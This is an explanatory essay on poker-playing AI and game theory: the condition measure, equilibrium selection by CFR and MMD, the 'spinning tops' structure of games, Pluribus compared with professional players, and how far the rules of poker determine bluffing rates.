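In 2008 Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm introduced a number that links exploitability to distance from equilibrium. Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina (2010), in *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm*, call it the *condition measure*, κ. It is the smallest number that makes this true for every pair of policies:

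distance to the nearest equilibrium ≤ κ × (first player's exploitability + second player's exploitability)

Distance here means straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. Gilpin and his co-authors proved that κ is always finite, so a pair of policies must approach the set of equilibria as its exploitability approaches zero. But κ depends on the game and can be very large.

In this example game, the first player picks Top or Bottom and the second picks Left or Right. The table shows the first player's winnings in chips.

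| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | −0.01 | +1 |
| Bottom | +0.01 | −1 |

At equilibrium, the first player picks Top half the time, the second picks Left 100 times in 101, and both break even on average. A first player who always picks Top can lose at most 0.01 chips per game, because the best reply is Left. One who always picks Bottom can lose 1 chip per game. These two strategies are equally far from the equilibrium strategy, but always picking Bottom is 100 times as exploitable as always picking Top.

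For this game, κ is about 71. Changing the two small payoffs from 0.01 to 1 would lower κ to about 0.71, and changing them to 0.0001 would raise it to about 7,100. An agent could therefore have very low exploitability and still be far from the game's only equilibrium policy.

Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, give an example with three options per player and payoffs of up to 1. When the smallest payoff is 0.01, one player can always pick an option that the equilibrium policy uses less than 1 per cent of the time and give up less than 0.01.

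However, they also show that such games are unusual. Adding a small random amount to every payoff in a table almost certainly produces a game with just one equilibrium. The new game is also very likely to have a moderate κ, which grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of options and the inverse of the size of the random changes. This is good theoretical support for the convergence argument, since it suggests that low exploitability usually means similar play.

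The theorem gives weaker support in poker. The rules fix poker's payoffs, and many different plans of play earn exactly the same amount. Random changes to the payoffs would break these ties. Each option in the theorem is also a complete plan for the whole game, and larger games have so many plans that even a polynomial limit would be useless.

Researchers would need κ for limit hold'em to convert Cepheus's exploitability of about 1 mbb/g into a distance. Mordukhovich and colleagues give an exact formula for κ in games written as a table, but warn that calculating such a measure can be as hard as solving the original problem.

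### One equilibrium policy or many

Kuhn poker has a single equilibrium policy for the second player and a family of them for the first. The choice is even wider in one of the small games in *The Curvature Shadow* (2026), where an equilibrium player can use the safe options anywhere from never to always.

When a game has more than one equilibrium, the algorithm can determine which one an agent reaches. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) tested several algorithms on six games whose equilibria were all known, including Kuhn poker, and found that the result depended on the algorithm, not the random seed. MMD and R-NaD, which both pull the policy toward a reference, reached the most random equilibrium when that reference was uniform play. In Kuhn poker they reached 99.7 per cent of the greatest possible randomness. CFR tended to drift toward the edge of the set of equilibria. But the two kinds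 of algorithm differed only in games with lopsided sets of equilibria, and it is still a conjecture that pulling toward uniform play leads to the most random equilibrium in general.

A designer can also choose the equilibrium. According to *Preference-CFR* (2024), ordinary CFR in Kuhn poker reached α = 0.2, meaning the first player bluffs with a jack 20% of the time, from every starting policy. A modified version that favours actions the designer chooses reached other values of α about as quickly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that CFR's average policy moved back and forth along the family of equilibria during 2,000 cycles, so the result may also depend on when training stops.

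The most random policy in the Kuhn family also has α close to 0.2, if every information set counts equally. CFR and MMD may therefore bluff at nearly the same rate in this game, even though the family allows any rate from zero to a third. If so, agreement between two algorithms would not prove that the game fixes the strategy.

### Spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers another reason to expect strong players to be alike. It compares the strategies in a game to an upright spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of styles that beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. There are many such styles at middling skill but few near the highest skill levels.

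As part of their evidence, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be very wide. In a long game, players can encode their identities in their early moves while either side can still win. Each can then win or lose on purpose, depending on the opponent. Using this idea, they prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof doesn't establish that the top is narrow.

The researchers relied on experiments for that, using nine games that included tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on very small boards. For most of the games, they created 2,000 agents, mainly by varying how far ahead a search program looked and which random seed it used. Some agents tried to lose. The researchers found an equilibrium mixture of the agents, set aside every agent in it as the strongest group, and repeated the process with the rest. The groups were largest at medium strength and got smaller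 toward the top.

The method itself may have narrowed the top. In tic-tac-toe, a program that searches nine moves ahead can reach the end of the game and doesn't need random moves, so changing its random seed makes no difference. The researchers also removed any agent that got exactly the same results as another against every opponent, even if the two made different moves. A narrow top therefore means that few strong styles get different results, but many more may play differently and score the same.

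The StarCraft II data have a different problem. All 900 agents came from training one system, AlphaStar, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape may reflect that system more than the game.

Kuhn poker didn't fit the pattern. Its 64 deterministic plans looked more like those in Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields. In Blotto, the groups keep growing toward the top because stronger play requires mixing more plans. This doesn't show that strong poker players play differently, because one randomised policy can combine many plans. Czarnecki and colleagues studied only deterministic strategies and left randomised ones for future work.

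Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) objected in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* that computer-generated strategies may differ from human ones, and looked for the same shape in over a billion human chess games. Cycles were most common at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players were, and became rarer at higher ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. These results make the account more plausible for games without hidden cards, but they are weaker evidence about poker, where strong players need to randomise.

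### Pluribus and human experts

If the game determines good play, a program that has never seen human poker should rediscover what human experts know. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, is such a program for six-player poker. It learned by playing copies of itself, starting from random play, using a form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Computing its basic strategy took eight days on one server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During a hand, it searched for improvements to that strategy.

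Pluribus then played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time. It won 48 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25.

Pluribus agreed with expert opinion on *limping*, entering a hand by just calling the big blind. Experts consider this a mistake for everyone except the player with the small blind, who has already paid half. Pluribus tried limping early in training and gradually gave it up. It had no human games to copy, so this is good evidence that the game itself makes limping a poor strategy.

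A player *donk bets* by calling an opponent's bet in one round and then betting first in the next, instead of waiting for that opponent to bet again. Experts traditionally considered this a beginner's mistake, but Pluribus did it far more often than the professionals. The experts may have been wrong, in which case better players should converge on donk betting. Or donk betting and avoiding it may earn nearly the same amount. Pluribus's overall win doesn't settle this, because donk betting may not have contributed to it.

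There is also less reason to expect convergence in a six-player game, because policies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined, as in three-player Kuhn poker. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but players who choose their points from different equilibria may not end up evenly spaced. CFR isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in such games, but it provably stops using actions that are always worse than some alternative, so strong players should still agree to some extent, regardless of how many there are.

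### What professionals learned from solvers

Brown said that some of Pluribus's strategies "might even change the way pros play the game", according to Carnegie Mellon University. Within a few years, solvers had changed how professionals play. Professionals memorise a solver's answers for common situations and look for general lessons in rarer ones, according to Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*. The former professional Liv Boeree says that anyone who played against the best players for high stakes without studying solvers would "get eaten alive".

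In *Don’t Play Like a Solver (But Think Like a Solver)* (2023), Phil Galfond, who played professionally before and after solvers appeared, says their biggest effect was on bet sizes. He says players became more comfortable with both very small bets and bets larger than the pot.

The apparent convergence among professionals is poor evidence that the game determines the strategy, because they studied similar programs and may have become more alike by copying them. The agreement between Pluribus and human experts on limping is better evidence because they reached it separately.

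Professionals also depart from solver play on purpose, partly because people can't reproduce it. In an example from Galfond, a solver might bet a quarter of the pot 90 per cent of the time when the fourth public card is the five of hearts, but bet three quarters of the pot only 20 per cent of the time when it is the six. Few people could remember such distinctions, and an early bet that depends on perfect play later may be a mistake for someone who can't play that well. Galfond prefers to learn the reasons behind a solver's choices and use a simpler strategy.

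The other reason is profit. If an opponent never bluffs, calling with a hand that beats only bluffs loses money, however often a solver would call. But a player who adjusts also becomes exploitable. Igor Kurganov, another former professional, told Scientific American that players adjust less against opponents they consider at least as good as themselves. Galfond would still look for weaknesses in players near his own level, because everyone has some. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) says that professionals generally recommend mixing balanced and exploitative play. Strong players may therefore play more alike against one another than against weak opponents.

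### Whether to bluff, how often and with what

The claim that bluffing comes from the game has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that the rules make some bluffing profitable. The strong version is that they also determine how often a skilled player bluffs and with which hands.

The weak claim has good support. In Leduc hold'em, the DQN and CFR agents both raised with weak cards. In Kuhn poker, every equilibrium requires the second player to bluff. But the first player in Kuhn poker can play perfectly without ever bluffing, and nobody can profit by bluffing against an opponent who always calls.

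The strong claim is true for the second player in Kuhn poker and false for the first. Yet the rules still restrict the first player, because they determine what share of the bets must be bluffs. Suppose a player bets b chips into a pot of p chips, with hands that either always win or always lose when the opponent calls. The opponent risks b to win p + b, so calling and folding are equally good when

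share of bluffs × (p + b) = (1 − share of bluffs) × b

which gives

share of bluffs = b / (p + 2b)

In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player bluffs with a jack once for every three bets with a king, however often the player bets. Two strong agents could therefore bluff at very different rates and still have the same proportion of bluffs among their bets. For a pot-sized bet, that proportion would be a third instead of a quarter.

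The rules may also fix how often a player takes an action without fixing which hands the player takes it with. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) reports running CFR for 10 billion steps on a version of von Neumann's poker model. The bettor's strategy matched the theory. The caller's strategy was also an equilibrium policy, but which middling hands it called with was partly arbitrary. These hands all beat a bluff and lose to a strong hand, so against a perfect bettor it doesn't matter which of them the caller uses, as long as it calls often enough. Calling with the better ones would earn more if the bettor made mistakes.

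### How much freedom does the game leave?

The best argument that the game fixes the strategy is that very different methods have arrived at some of the same play. Pluribus gave up limping without human advice, and every equilibrium player must balance bluffs against strong bets. Exact ties in strength between policies may also be rare outside simple games. If so, better training should make agents more alike, and many of today's differences are errors that training hasn't yet removed.

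Algorithms can produce different policies even when they make no errors. Preference-CFR reached several different equilibria of Kuhn poker just by favouring certain actions. In larger games, some actions have nearly equal value, so an agent's behaviour can change a lot with little loss in expected value, and nobody can train an agent to the point where that loss disappears. AlphaExploitem shows that an agent can do better against weak opponents by moving away from equilibrium.

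The evidence so far supports the weak claim and shows that the strong one doesn't hold in general. It doesn't establish how much choice of strategy the rules leave in games the size of Leduc hold'em or larger, but researchers could measure this directly.

In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose the second player follows the equilibrium policy except when bluffing, and may give up at most 0.01 chips per hand to a best response. That player must bluff with 30 to 36 per cent of jacks after a check. The first player has a much wider range even without giving up any chips.

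Researchers could calculate similar ranges for Leduc hold'em by using linear programming to find the highest and lowest bluffing rates among all policies below a chosen level of exploitability. They could then train several agents with each algorithm until the agents reach that level, and see where in the range each one falls.

A narrow range of bluffing rates would mean that the game fixes how often strong players bluff. If the range were wide and agents trained by the same algorithm clustered together, the algorithm would be the better explanation. All the agents might also land in the same part of a wide range, perhaps because they all began with random play. Researchers could test this explanation by starting some agents from a policy that rarely bluffs, or by giving MMD such a policy as its magnet.
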